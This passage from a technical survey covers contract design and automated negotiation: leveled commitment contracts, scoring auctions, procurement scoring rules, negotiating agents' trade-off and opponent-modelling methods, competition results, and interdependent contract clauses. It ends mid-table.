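In their example, one agent (the customer) needs a task done and another (the contractor) could do it. The customer expects an outside offer to do the task for between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, and the contractor expects an outside offer of work paying between 0 and 110. No binding contract suits both, because the customer won't pay more than its average alternative of 50 and the contractor won't accept less than its average of 55.

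The customer and the contractor can both gain from a contract at a price of 52.5 that the customer can leave by paying 30 and the contractor by paying 20. The contractor has to decide first whether to leave.

- The customer leaves if it finds someone who will do the task for less than 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening.
- The contractor would leave for any offer above 72.5 if it looked only at its own penalty. In fact it holds out for 87, because the customer might leave first and pay it 30.
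- The customer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the contractor's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7.

The contractor's reluctance is sometimes wasteful. With an outside offer of 80, it would get 60 after paying its penalty, which beats the contract price. But waiting is worth about 65, so it stays, and usually ends up with 52.5. Sandholm and Lesser prove that withdrawal penalties can still make deals possible. They also prove that for any binding contract, some leveled contract gives both sides a higher expected payoff if the customer might get an outside price below the contractor's average offer, or the contractor might get an offer above the customer's average price. The proofs assume risk-neutral agents, independent outside offers within known limits, and probabilities that both sides know, though firms seldom know each other's prospects that well.

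The rules for withdrawing can have the agents decide in turn or simultaneously, and can require both or neither to pay if both withdraw. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that all these versions produce the same expected total payoff once the price and penalties are optimised for each. This doesn't hold if the agents aren't risk-neutral.

Simulations have tested longer chains of contracts, where one withdrawal can set off another. Anderson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, found that leveled contracts did significantly better than binding ones. Agents could leave and rejoin contracts endlessly, which the researchers prevented by raising the penalties over time on a shared clock. In *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), low penalties above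 zero worked best in every setting, whether or not the agents looked ahead. Lesser (2011) and a colleague let agents negotiate the penalties along with the price, and total payoffs were higher than with penalties set from outside. The simulated agents in these studies could always turn to somebody else, but a supplier that has already bought special tooling for one customer should ask for a much larger penalty.

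### Publishing the trade-offs

A buyer facing one supplier has good reason to hide how much it would pay for speed. If there are several suppliers, the buyer can publish its trade-offs and let them compete. In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a rule that turns price and quality into points, each supplier offers a package, and the package with the highest score wins.

The economist Yeon-Koo Che proved in *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993) that a buyer does better with a scoring rule that rewards quality less than the obvious choice, the buyer's own value function, would.

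Suppose two suppliers can each deliver in ten weeks at a cost of £100,000. Delivery in six weeks is worth £16,000 more to the buyer, and costs a nimble supplier an extra £4,000 and a clumsy one an extra £12,000. Each supplier has an even chance of being nimble, and only the supplier knows its own type. They keep improving their offers until one drops out. The table compares a reward for fast delivery equal to its true value of £16,000 with a reward of £5,000. For each, it gives the price the buyer pays minus the true value of any speed it gets.

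| Suppliers | Chance | Net cost with a £16,000 reward | Net cost with a £5,000 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nimble | 25% | £88,000 | £88,000 |
| One of each | 50% | £96,000 | £89,000 |
| Both clumsy | 25% | £96,000 | £100,000 |
| Average | | £94,000 | £91,500 |

The buyer saves money when one supplier is nimble and the other is clumsy. With the honest reward, the clumsy supplier can offer six weeks for £112,000, so the nimble one can charge almost that much and keep £8,000. With the smaller reward of £5,000, the clumsy supplier's best offer is ten weeks for £100,000, so the nimble one can charge only £105,000 for six. But when both suppliers are clumsy, the smaller reward gets the buyer slow delivery, even though faster delivery would have been worth the cost. If fewer than about 22% of suppliers were nimble, the honest reward would be better for the buyer.

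When quality can vary smoothly, as in Che's model, some reduction is always worthwhile. The last bit of quality is worth barely more than it costs, so losing it hardly matters, while the winner's profit falls noticeably. Let *V*(*q*) be the buyer's value for quality *q*, and *c*(*q*, θ) the cost to a supplier of type θ, where a higher θ means higher costs. The best rule rewards one more unit of quality at

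*V*′(*q*) − [*F*(θ)/*f*(θ)] *c*_*q*θ(*q*, θ)

Here *F*(θ) is the share of suppliers with lower costs than type θ, who would all earn more if type θ had to supply higher quality, and *f*(θ) is the density of suppliers at θ. The last factor is how fast the cost of extra quality rises with θ. For the lowest-cost supplier, *F*(θ) is zero, so its quality isn't distorted.

The buyer must commit not to renegotiate, as with Pratt and Zeckhauser's menus of contracts, even when a clumsy supplier wins with ten-week delivery. Che showed that without this commitment, the only workable scoring rule is the buyer's true value function.

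In Che's model, suppliers differ in only one hidden respect. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, allow for several, such as separate costs for speed and for durability. They show that scoring auctions still beat other common procedures, including price-only auctions with minimum quality standards. Such standards can rule out a good package, as a flat price limit can. Asker and Cantillon (2010) compare scoring auctions with bargaining with one supplier at a time. They find that the lower prices from competition outweigh the greater flexibility over the product that bargaining allows.

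### Weights and price formulas in public procurement

Public bodies often have to publish their scoring rules. The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, allows them to award a contract to the "most advantageous tender" and requires them to describe how they will assess bids. If they use several criteria, they must indicate the relative importance of each, for instance as percentages. Like any weight, a percentage can be interpreted only if the range of values on each criterion is known, and its effect also depends on the formula that converts prices into points.

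*Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions*, by Andreyanov, examines 3,228 Russian public procurement auctions from 2011 to 2013. The price score was the percentage by which a bid undercut the reserve price, the most the public body would pay. The quality score ran from 0 to 100 and reflected factors such as experience and staff qualifications. Price had a weight of either 0.80 or 0.55. One quality point was worth 0.25% of the reserve price at the higher weight and about 0.82%, more than three times as much, at the lower. Even with a price weight of 0.80, quality could matter nearly as much as price. If every bid is between 70% and 100% of the reserve price, price can separate two bidders by at most 24 points, and quality by as much as 20.

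| Sector | Winner's discount, price weight 0.80 | Winner's discount, price weight 0.55 | Winner's quality, price weight 0.80 | Winner's quality, price weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 30.7% | 19.6% | 79.7 | 87.9 |
| Research | 32.8% | 16.7% | 73.8 | 85.4 |
| Legal | 52.3% | 17.3% | 82.8 | 94.5 |
| Technical design | 36.3% | 20.8% | 74.0 | 87.7 |
| Security | 19.9% | 13.4% | 84.7 | 76.6 |

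Under the higher price weight, winners gave larger discounts in every sector and had lower quality scores in every sector except security. These differences can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the contracts also differed. The average legal contract, for example, was worth about $5,600 under the higher price weight and about $100,000 under the lower one.

In a hypothetical example that isolates the effect of the rule, firm A bids £100,000 with a quality score of 70, and firm B bids £120,000 with a score of 85. The reserve price is £200,000. Many buyers use a different price formula, which gives the lowest bid 100 points. Every other bid gets 100 times the lowest price divided by that bid's price.

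| Price formula | Price weight | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount from reserve price | 0.80 | 54.0 | 49.0 | A |
| Discount from reserve price | 0.55 | 59.0 | 60.3 | B |
| Relative to lowest bid | 0.55 | 86.5 | 84.1 | A |
| Relative to lowest bid, with firm C | 0.55 | 64.5 | 65.8 | B |

In the last row, firm C has bid £60,000 with a quality score of zero. C comes last with 55 points, but its bid changes the winner from A to B. This couldn't happen with a value function, because the buyer's preference between A and B wouldn't depend on an offer it rejects. The scoring rule also gives B a reason to arrange a losing bid from a friendly firm.

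Other buyers divide the price by the quality score, or use a similar ratio, and choose the lowest result. Andreyanov notes that Alaska, Colorado and Florida use such rules for various public works, while Delaware, Idaho and Oregon use weighted sums. He estimated the Russian bidders' costs from their bids and simulated both kinds of rule. For every ratio rule, some weighted sum produced the same average quality at a lower price, saving between 0.4% and 4%. His model treats each firm's quality as fixed, which is reasonable for years of experience. But bidders can choose a delivery date, so the estimate may not apply to contracts like the buyer's.

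## How software agents make trade-off offers

A public body applies its scoring rule to the bids it receives, but a software agent negotiating for the buyer must also make its own offers without knowing the supplier's weights or reservation value.

### The standard agent

Most negotiating agents in the research literature have a reservation value, a deadline and an additive scoring function that uses their principal's weights. They negotiate in turns, with one agent proposing a complete contract and the other accepting it, making a counter-offer or walking away. If the deadline passes without a deal, each side falls back on its BATNA.

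Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, built agents like this for business processes, telecommunications networks and online commerce. Like Raiffa, they set game theory aside because the parties lack the probabilities it needs. They add that reasoning through every possible sequence of offers would take too much computation. Their agents follow rules of thumb instead, and they acknowledge that, as a result, they can't say which strategies are best replies to each other.

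One rule tells the agent how good its next offer should be for itself. A common version lowers a target score as the deadline approaches:

*s*(*t*) = *r* + (*s*₀ − *r*)(1 − *t*/*T*)^γ

Here *s*₀ is the opening target, *r* is the reservation value, *t* is the current round and *T* is the last round. The exponent γ sets the pace. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) use a formula of this form to set the acceptance threshold of the simplest negotiator they test. The targets below are for a buyer that opens at its ideal score of 1, has a reservation value of 0.4 and must finish in 20 rounds.

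| Exponent γ | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

An agent with a low exponent concedes little until late in the negotiation. This gets it a better deal when the opponent concedes first, but two such agents may run out of time before they agree.

The other rule determines when an agent accepts an offer. Faratin and colleagues' agent accepts a contract that scores higher than the one it is about to propose. This is sensible mid-negotiation, since the agent would otherwise ask for less than it was just offered, but it can be foolish near the deadline. If the supplier's latest offer scores 0.54 and the buyer's next proposal would score 0.55, the buyer refuses, risking a drop to 0.40 for a possible gain of 0.01. The negotiator tested by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues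 avoids this by accepting anything above its floor on its last turn.

### Concessions and trade-offs

Many different contracts can reach the same target score, so the score alone doesn't determine which one to offer. If the buyer's last offer was the contract in the middle of every range, its agent can now make a concession, which lowers its own score, or a trade-off, which keeps that score the same. In a trade-off, the agent moves along the iso-value curve to another contract that the supplier may like better.

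| Buyer's offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last offer | £120,000 | 6 weeks | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concession | £124,000 | 6 weeks | 2 years | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Trade-off | £132,000 | 2 weeks | 1 year | 0.50 | 0.78 |

In the trade-off, the buyer asks for delivery four weeks sooner, which is worth £16,000 to it. In return, it gives up a year of warranty, which it values at £4,000, and adds £12,000 to the price. The supplier's score rises by 0.18 from the higher price and 0.15 from the shorter warranty, and falls by only 0.05 from the faster delivery. To raise the supplier's score to 0.78 through price alone, the buyer would have to pay about £138,700, and its own score would fall to 0.27.

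The agent can just as easily move along the curve in the wrong direction. A contract at £104,000 with delivery in ten weeks and a two-year warranty also scores 0.50 for the buyer, but only 0.31 for the supplier. The agent needs some indication of which direction is better for the supplier.

### Staying close to the opponent's last offer

Faratin and colleagues take the clue from the opponent's latest proposal. A seller who asks £20 for a service will presumably prefer £18 to £10, so an offer that resembles what the other side has just proposed has a reasonable chance of pleasing it. If the agent's last offer was *x* and the opponent replied with *y*, the agent chooses

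trade-off(*x*, *y*) = the contract *z* with *V*(*z*) = *V*(*x*) that has the largest Sim(*z*, *y*)

Similarity is a weighted average over the issues:

Sim(*z*, *y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ Simⱼ(*z*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ)

The weights add up to 1 and are the agent's guess at how much each issue matters to the *opponent*. For a numerical issue, the simplest measure is Simⱼ = 1 − |*h*(*z*ⱼ) − *h*(*y*ⱼ)|, where *h* converts each level to a scale from 0 to 1. An issue without a natural scale can have several such measures. To compare car colours, Faratin and colleagues rate each colour for warmth, luminosity and visibility, and weight these ratings 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Yellow and violet have similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on these ratings, so their overall similarity is 0.27.

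Suppose the supplier's last offer was £136,000, delivery in eight weeks and a one-year warranty. It scores 0.15 for the buyer, whose own last offer scored 0.50, so the buyer's agent has to find another 0.35 while changing the supplier's offer as little as possible. The search goes like this:

1. Start at the supplier's offer and divide the missing score into equal steps. With seven steps, each must add 0.05.
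2. Generate a batch of candidate contracts that each add 0.05 to the buyer's score, by splitting the gain at random among the issues.
3. Keep the candidate most similar to the supplier's offer, and generate the next batch from that one.
4. Stop on reaching the iso-value curve, where the buyer scores 0.50, and propose the contract found there.

Three of the candidates in the first batch might put the whole gain on a single issue. If the agent has guessed the supplier's weights correctly, their similarities are:

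| Candidate | Change | Similarity to supplier's offer |
|---|---|---|
| £136,000, 7 weeks, 1 year | one week sooner | 0.99 |
| £132,000, 8 weeks, 1 year | £4,000 cheaper | 0.94 |
| £136,000, 8 weeks, 2 years | one more year | 0.85 |

The agent chooses delivery for this step and the next five, until delivery reaches two weeks and can't improve further. It then uses the last step to lower the price, arriving at £132,000, two weeks and one year, the same trade-off as before. It has in effect ranked the issues by the ratio of the two parties' weights, using guesses in place of the supplier's actual weights. Random splitting makes the actual path less tidy, so a real search needs many candidates at every step to come close to this result.

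The search takes little computation. An earlier paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, works out the average time needed to generate one candidate contract. The program passes through the issues repeatedly, each time giving every issue a random part of the gain it could still make. On average a pass uses up half of what remains, so after *k* passes 1/2^*k* of the possible gain is left. The program rejects any step that would need more than 99% of the possible gain, so it needs at most about 1 + log₂100 passes, or eight. Each pass handles each issue once, so the average time is proportional to the number of issues. With 40 steps and 100 candidates a step, the agent examines only 4,000 contracts.

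This speed depends on additive scores. The program has to turn "another 0.05 on delivery" back into a date, which it can do only if delivery adds its own separate amount to the total. Faratin and colleagues point out that the idea of similarity doesn't need this assumption, though their algorithm does, and contracts with interdependent clauses need other search methods. At least one issue, usually price, must also vary continuously so that the last step can land on the curve.

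### Where similarity misleads

A counter-offer can resemble the other side's last offer without improving on it. Suppose the supplier had included a two-year warranty in its last offer as a sweetener, at £136,000 with delivery in eight weeks. The buyer's agent would move delivery to two weeks and stop there, because that brings its score to 0.50. The supplier would score 0.69. Shortening the warranty to one year and taking £4,000 off the price would have left the buyer at 0.50 and the supplier at 0.78. But the search only moves issues in its own side's favour, and the formula would count a shorter warranty as a departure from the supplier's offer, even though the supplier would prefer it. If the supplier also makes trade-offs, it can correct this in the next round.

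The method also needs a reasonable estimate of the opponent's weights. If the buyer's agent has no information about them and assumes that all three issues matter equally to the supplier, it will respond to the original offer by cutting the price, because the buyer gives price the most weight. It then proposes £108,000, eight weeks and one year, which scores 0.495 for the supplier, slightly less than the contract in the middle.

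Faratin and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter. Their two agents negotiated over four issues with these weights:

| | Price | Quality | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Opponent | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The agent made a single trade-off offer under each of four conditions. It had the opponent's exact weights, only their order of importance, equal weights for every issue, or random weights. The researchers also varied how extensively the agent searched, and compared it with a program that chose candidates without considering similarity.

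When the search generated only five candidates per step, or ran in a single step, the new offer was usually no better for the opponent than the old one, and often worse. The one exception was a single-step search with 100 candidates and exact weights. In two of the single-step trials, choosing candidates at random worked better than choosing them by similarity, a result the researchers attribute to chance. With 40 steps, increasing the number of candidates from five to 100 improved results considerably, but increasing it from 100 to 200 made no clear difference.

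Knowing the order of the opponent's weights worked about as well as knowing the weights themselves. Random weights gave significantly poorer results than any other condition because they misdirected the search. Faratin and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent with no information about the opponent's weights use equal weights until it learns more.

That advice probably depends partly on the weights they chose. The player cared most about quality and then time, the two issues the opponent cared about least. An agent with equal weights improves its own favourite issues first, which happened to be right here. In the buyer's case, both parties put price first, so equal weights mislead the agent. The published results also come from single runs rather than averages over many.

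A second set of experiments covered whole negotiations, with a deadline of 20 offers and equal weights in the similarity formula. Some agents only conceded. A "smart" agent made trade-offs until the two sides' offers stopped getting closer, then lowered its target score by 0.05 and resumed making trade-offs. Others alternated between conceding and making trade-offs, or chose between them at random. With these weights, splitting every issue down the middle gives the two agents a total of 1.00, and the best possible total is 1.60.

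Two smart agents had the highest joint score, but they needed 19 rounds, one short of the deadline. A smart agent paired with an alternating one scored 1.27 in 14 rounds, two alternating agents scored 1.18 in 13, and an alternating agent paired with a pure conceder scored 1.08 in 12. Two random agents scored 0.99. Trade-offs therefore find joint gains but take time, and an agent that never concedes may find an excellent contract too late. The joint scores don't show who got the larger share. Faratin and colleagues argue that agents meant to maximize the joint score have reason to adopt the method. An agent meant to maximize only its own score might do better to wait while the other side searches.

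### Estimating the opponent's weights

The obvious way to improve an agent's trade-off offers is to learn the opponent's weights from its behaviour. Faratin and colleagues were doubtful because an explicit model is hard to build, an agent with many opponents needs one for each, and the estimates become reliable only after many offers. Still, every offer contains some information about the weights, and later designers have tried to use it.

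Suppose the supplier, bargaining straightforwardly, makes three offers.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £140,000 | 10 weeks | 1 year | 1.00 |
| 2 | £140,000 | 6 weeks | 1 year | 0.95 |
| 3 | £136,000 | 2 weeks | 1 year | 0.84 |

The frequency method assumes that negotiators give way first on what matters least to them, so it treats an issue that rarely changes as important. Suppose that over three successive offers, delivery changes twice, price once and warranty never. A simple version of the method gives each issue one point, plus one for each time it stayed the same, so price has two points, delivery one and warranty three. Dividing by the total of six gives estimated weights of 0.33 for price, 0.17 for delivery and 0.50 for warranty.

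The true weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the method wrongly ranked warranty above price. This happened because it counted the price change as a full change, although the price moved by only a tenth of its range. The estimates are still good enough to use, because dividing the buyer's weights by them puts delivery first, then price, then warranty. That order is correct, and the buyer's agent needs only the order when the contract is additive.

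In the Bayesian method, the agent starts with a list of candidate weightings and gives each a probability. It also makes an assumption about how fast the supplier is likely to concede. When an offer arrives, the agent calculates the offer's score under each weighting. It raises a weighting's probability if the score is close to the one expected at that stage, and lowers it otherwise.

For example, an agent might start with three candidates, each with a probability of one-third, and expect the supplier's offers to score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 for the supplier. It models deviations from these scores as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

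| Candidate weights (price, delivery, warranty) | Score of offer 2 | Score of offer 3 | Probability after offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 47% |
| Warranty first (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 53% |
| Delivery first (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.37 | almost 0% |

If delivery mattered most to the supplier, it would probably not have given up nearly two-thirds of its score in two moves, so the agent rules out that candidate. The agent can't tell the other two apart, because the supplier has never moved on warranty. But it has learned that the supplier gives up little by delivering fast.

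Both methods assume that the supplier's offers honestly reflect its preferences. A supplier that knows this can keep delivery fixed at ten weeks and concede on the issues it cares about. Its second offer might be £136,000 with an 18-month warranty, and its third £132,000 with a two-year warranty. The frequency method would then estimate weights of 0.2 for price, 0.6 for delivery and 0.2 for warranty, and the Bayesian agent would give the delivery-first candidate a probability of 85%.

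The supplier has to concede more to mislead the Bayesian agent than to mislead one that uses the frequency method. In this case it had to make an offer with a utility of only 0.73 to itself. Token changes, such as £139,000 with a 13-month warranty and then £138,000 with 14 months, would leave the probability of the delivery-first candidate at about 28%, slightly below where it began. The frequency method ignores the size of a change, so these token offers would mislead it as much as the larger concessions.

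Misleading the buyer's agent does not by itself help the supplier. An agent that believes those frequency estimates will conclude that each week of faster delivery costs the supplier about £15,000, when the true figure is £833, and will stop asking for speed. If it still aims for a score of 0.50, it will next propose £104,000 with ten-week delivery and a two-year warranty, which is worth 0.31 to the supplier. As with misreported weights, a lie this large keeps the two sides from finding the joint gain. The supplier profits only if it then offers faster delivery itself and makes it look like a sacrifice. For example, it could propose two-week delivery with a one-year warranty at £139,000, which scores 0.89 for the supplier and 0.41 for the buyer, just above the buyer's reservation value. A buyer's agent that thinks the supplier has made a large concession may not press for more.

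The buyer's acceptance rule uses only the buyer's own scores, which limits the harm from a wrong estimate. The error can lead the agent to ask for the wrong things or stop bargaining too early, but it can't make the agent accept a contract below the reservation value.

Faratin and colleagues describe a problem they call silent out-guessing. The probabilities an agent's designer sets are guesses about what opponents will do, and the opponents' designers are making similar guesses about the agent. A Bayesian agent that allowed for deceptive suppliers would need a probability of deception, and suppliers could adapt to that too.

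### What the agents competition has shown

Arguments like these are hard to settle by theory alone, so researchers run tournaments. The main one is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010 and describes itself as a benchmark for practical strategies for bidding, accepting and opponent modelling. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that in ANAC's classic format, each test problem consists of a set of issues and a private scoring function for each agent, and every agent plays every other under a fixed deadline.

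The result that most calls opponent modelling into question came from MiCRO, a very simple agent devised by Dave de Jonge. MiCRO ranks every possible contract by its own score and proposes the best one first. Each time the opponent makes a new proposal, MiCRO offers the next contract on its list. Otherwise, it repeats an old offer. According to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four editions of the competition without estimating anything about its opponents.

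In the running example, three possible settlements on each issue give 27 contracts. If both parties move down their own lists one place at a time, the first contract that both reach is £120,000, two-week delivery and a one-year warranty. It is ninth on the buyer's list and joint eleventh on the supplier's. It is efficient because any contract better for both would have been higher on both lists, so they would have reached it earlier. The agents find this joint gain without learning anything about each other's weights.

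De Avila-Armenta and colleagues take MiCRO's success as evidence that the classic test problems are too simple. That seems right, at least for problems small enough for every contract to be listed. No agent can work through the millions of contracts in a ten-issue template one offer at a time, and an opponent with many nearly equivalent contracts to propose can draw an agent that matches new offers one for one down its list. MiCRO's success does make a tournament win weaker evidence that the winner's opponent model was valuable, because patient concession would have been enough on the additive test problems used for years.

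The organisers have since made the problems harder. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that 142 researchers in 42 teams took part in 2025. In the Automated Negotiation League, a central agent negotiated with several others in sequence, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. A job hunter, for example, kept only the best offer, while a buyer needed a total of ten units from several sellers.

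This makes it much harder to decide whether to accept an offer. A buyer offered six units by the first seller has to estimate how many it will get from the other sellers. Two agents that approached this problem differently tied for first place.

| Agent | Score in the centre | Score at the edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
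| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals, each with a probability, stopping at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide how fast to concede. Both SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent made each decision as if no further deals would follow. Ignoring future deals limits what an agent can achieve, as Aydoğan and colleagues note, but it also avoids the rapid growth in combinations that overwhelmed several rivals' memory.

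The finalists' rankings depended heavily on their opponents. ANAC's *ANL 2025* lists UFunAtAgent eleventh of the twelve finalists in the qualifying round, but it finished third. ProbaBot qualified second and finished outside the top three.

In the Supply Chain Management League, agents run simulated factories, buying materials and selling products through many negotiations at once. In 2025, for the second year running, the winners relied on rules tailored to the simulation rather than elaborate models of their opponents. One of the three joint winners of the simpler track prioritised avoiding losses over making profits, and another proposed roughly equal shares of the gain to agree quickly. The winner of the harder track calculated its reservation values, the minimum prices it would accept, from expected production and storage costs. The 2024 winners were still at or near the top in 2025,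 whereas in earlier contests from 2020 onwards every finalist had beaten the previous year's winner. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that robustness and cost control often work better than opponent modelling in volatile markets. An agent dealing with many partners at once also has less to gain from understanding any one of them.

The 2026 negotiation league made estimation and deception part of the score. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives an example in which Anna is dividing fruit with Bart, who likes bananas best, and pretends that she does too. She can then "give up" the bananas and keep all the apples and cherries, whereas if she had been honest, they might have split the apples.

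An agent's score had two parts. The first was its advantage, the share it obtained of the distance between its reservation value and its best possible contract:

advantage = (*u*(*o*) − *r*)/(max *u* − *r*)

The second was a share of one extra point. At the end, the organisers compared each agent's estimate of the other's preferences with the true preferences. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of contracts in the same order, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If the two agents' estimates had accuracies τ_A and τ_B, agent A received τ_A/(τ_A + τ_B) of the point. An agent could therefore gain by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately or by making its own hard to estimate.

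Suppose the buyer and the supplier had competed under these rules and signed at £123,000, with two-week delivery and a one-year warranty. The buyer's advantage would be (0.6125 − 0.4)/0.6, or 0.35. If the buyer's estimate of the supplier had an accuracy of 0.8 and the supplier's estimate of the buyer was no better than chance, at 0.5, the buyer would get 0.62 of the extra point. Compared with an even split, that is worth as much to the buyer's total as another £5,500 off the price. The 2026 league therefore rewards agents for estimating their opponents' preferences and hiding their own. It can't show whether estimation leads to better contracts, because the estimates affect the score so much directly and an agent without an opponent model gets none of the extra point.

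ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* ended on 20 August 2026. Its closing leaderboard was based on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The organisers' default agent came last with 1,245. The leaderboard is not the official result, and Snake was not on the list of 32 agents running in the official competition.

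These bilateral contests leave out the rest of the market, and strategies that do well in them may fail when other negotiators are competing. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran nine kinds of negotiator at once in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargained over price and a matching procedure then decided which deals went ahead. Because price was the only issue, the tournament tested concession and acceptance but not trade-offs. A carrier's agent trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations was among the best when the market was balanced, securing a match 62% of the time. When shippers became scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its match rate fell to 16%. A second version, trained against rivals, was matched more than 91% of the time in every condition. As a shipper, though, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions,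 because some of its inputs in the tournament differed from those in training.

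## Contracts whose clauses depend on one another

Most of the agents described so far score each issue separately and add up the scores. This fails when the issues are interdependent, meaning that the value of a settlement on one issue depends on how another is settled.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier are considering two optional clauses. One requires the supplier to fit an electronic tag to every part, and the other requires the two firms to link their stock-control systems. Tags alone create work for both firms, because the supplier has to fit them and the buyer has to take them off. The link alone costs money but has no data to carry. With both clauses, the buyer's system can reorder parts automatically, which saves both firms money.

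| Clauses in the contract | Buyer's points | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Tags only | −1 | −1 |
| Link only | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

No additive score fits these numbers. If each clause alone is worth −1, the two together must score −2, so an agent that adds up clause scores would rule out the best contract. Even with correct scores, the parties can miss that contract if they consider one clause at a time. If they start with neither clause, adding either one lowers each side's score by a point, so they reject the change and never reach the contract that gives each of them 3.

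### Terms for combinations

The simplest repair is to add a term for the pair. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the contract includes tags and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x*₂ do the same for the link. Each side's utility is then

*u* = −*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 5*x*₁*x*₂

The 5 is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members, 3 − (−1) − (−1).

A utility function is *k*-additive if it is a sum of such terms and no term involves more than *k* clauses. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*, write it as

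*u*(*R*) = Σ α_*T*, summed over every group *T* contained in *R*

where *R* is the set of clauses in the contract and α_*T* is zero for any group of more than *k* clauses. An ordinary additive score has *k* = 1, and the tags example has *k* = 2. Any function of *n* yes-or-no clauses is *k*-additive with *k* = *n*, so the form excludes nothing until somebody limits *k*. With ten clauses, limiting *k* to 2 reduces the number of terms from 1,023 to 55.

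This is closely related to Keeney and Raiffa's multilinear form, which has a separate constant for every group of issues. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, start from the fact that any function of yes-or-no variables can be written as a polynomial like the one above. If the variables may also take values between 0 and 1, the polynomial becomes the multilinear form. A *k*-additive function is therefore a multilinear one in which the constants for groups of more than *k* issues are zero.

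The tags violate the utility independence that the multilinear theorem requires, because the buyer wants them only if the systems are linked. The polynomial still fits because it has to match the scores of only four contracts. Utility independence becomes important for an issue like delivery time, where the polynomial must also give the right score for every level between the best and the worst.

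Bargaining over a few items at a time can fail even when items interact only in pairs. Chevaleyre and colleagues study agents that exchange indivisible items and can pay each other. If all utilities are additive, the agents can reach the allocation with the highest total utility by trading one item at a time. If pairs of items interact, trading two at a time may not be enough. Suppose one agent values nothing, and the other values item 1 at one point but loses a point for each other item it holds alongside it. The second agent starts with everything except item 1. The only deal that raises total utility is for it to hand over all its items and receive item 1 at the same moment, however many items there are. Side payments don't help, because no smaller deal creates any gain to share.

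### Why checking every contract is hopeless

Each new yes-or-no clause doubles the number of possible contracts, because every existing contract can either include it or leave it out. Ten clauses allow 1,024 contracts, twenty allow about a million, and fifty allow about 10¹⁵. A program that checked a million contracts a second would take about a second to check every contract with twenty clauses and about 36 years with fifty.

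### A mediator that accepts temporary losses

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) describes a computer version of the single negotiating text that human mediators use. The contracts had 100 yes-or-no clauses. Each agent had its own table of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for every pairing of clauses, and its utility was the sum of the entries for all pairings of the clauses present. This utility function is 2-additive, and every clause interacts with every other.

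1. The mediator proposes a random contract, and each agent votes to accept or reject it.
2. If both accept, the mediator switches one clause at random and proposes the result.
3. If either rejects, the mediator returns to the last contract that both accepted and switches a random clause in that one.
4. The process ends after a fixed number of proposals.

The simplest agent is a hill-climber, which accepts a change to the contract only if the change raises its own utility. Two hill-climbers reached 98% of the best possible total utility when the clauses were independent, but only 87% when pairs of clauses interacted. They got stuck in the same way as the buyer and supplier do at the contract with neither clause.

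Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, often at first and rarely later on. An annealing agent accepts a loss of Δ*U* with probability

*P* = min(1, e^(−Δ*U*/*T*))

where *T*, the "temperature", falls over time. (Klein and colleagues print "max" instead of "min", an evident slip, because a probability can't exceed 1.) At a temperature of 2, the buyer and the supplier would each accept the one-point loss from tags with a probability of 0.61, so both would accept it 37% of the time. If the mediator then proposed the link, each would gain 4 points. By the time the temperature had fallen to 0.2, each would accept a one-point loss less than 1% of the time, so they would be unlikely to wander away from a good contract.

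The table gives each agent's result as a share of what it would get from its own ideal contract.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's result | Agent 2's result | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
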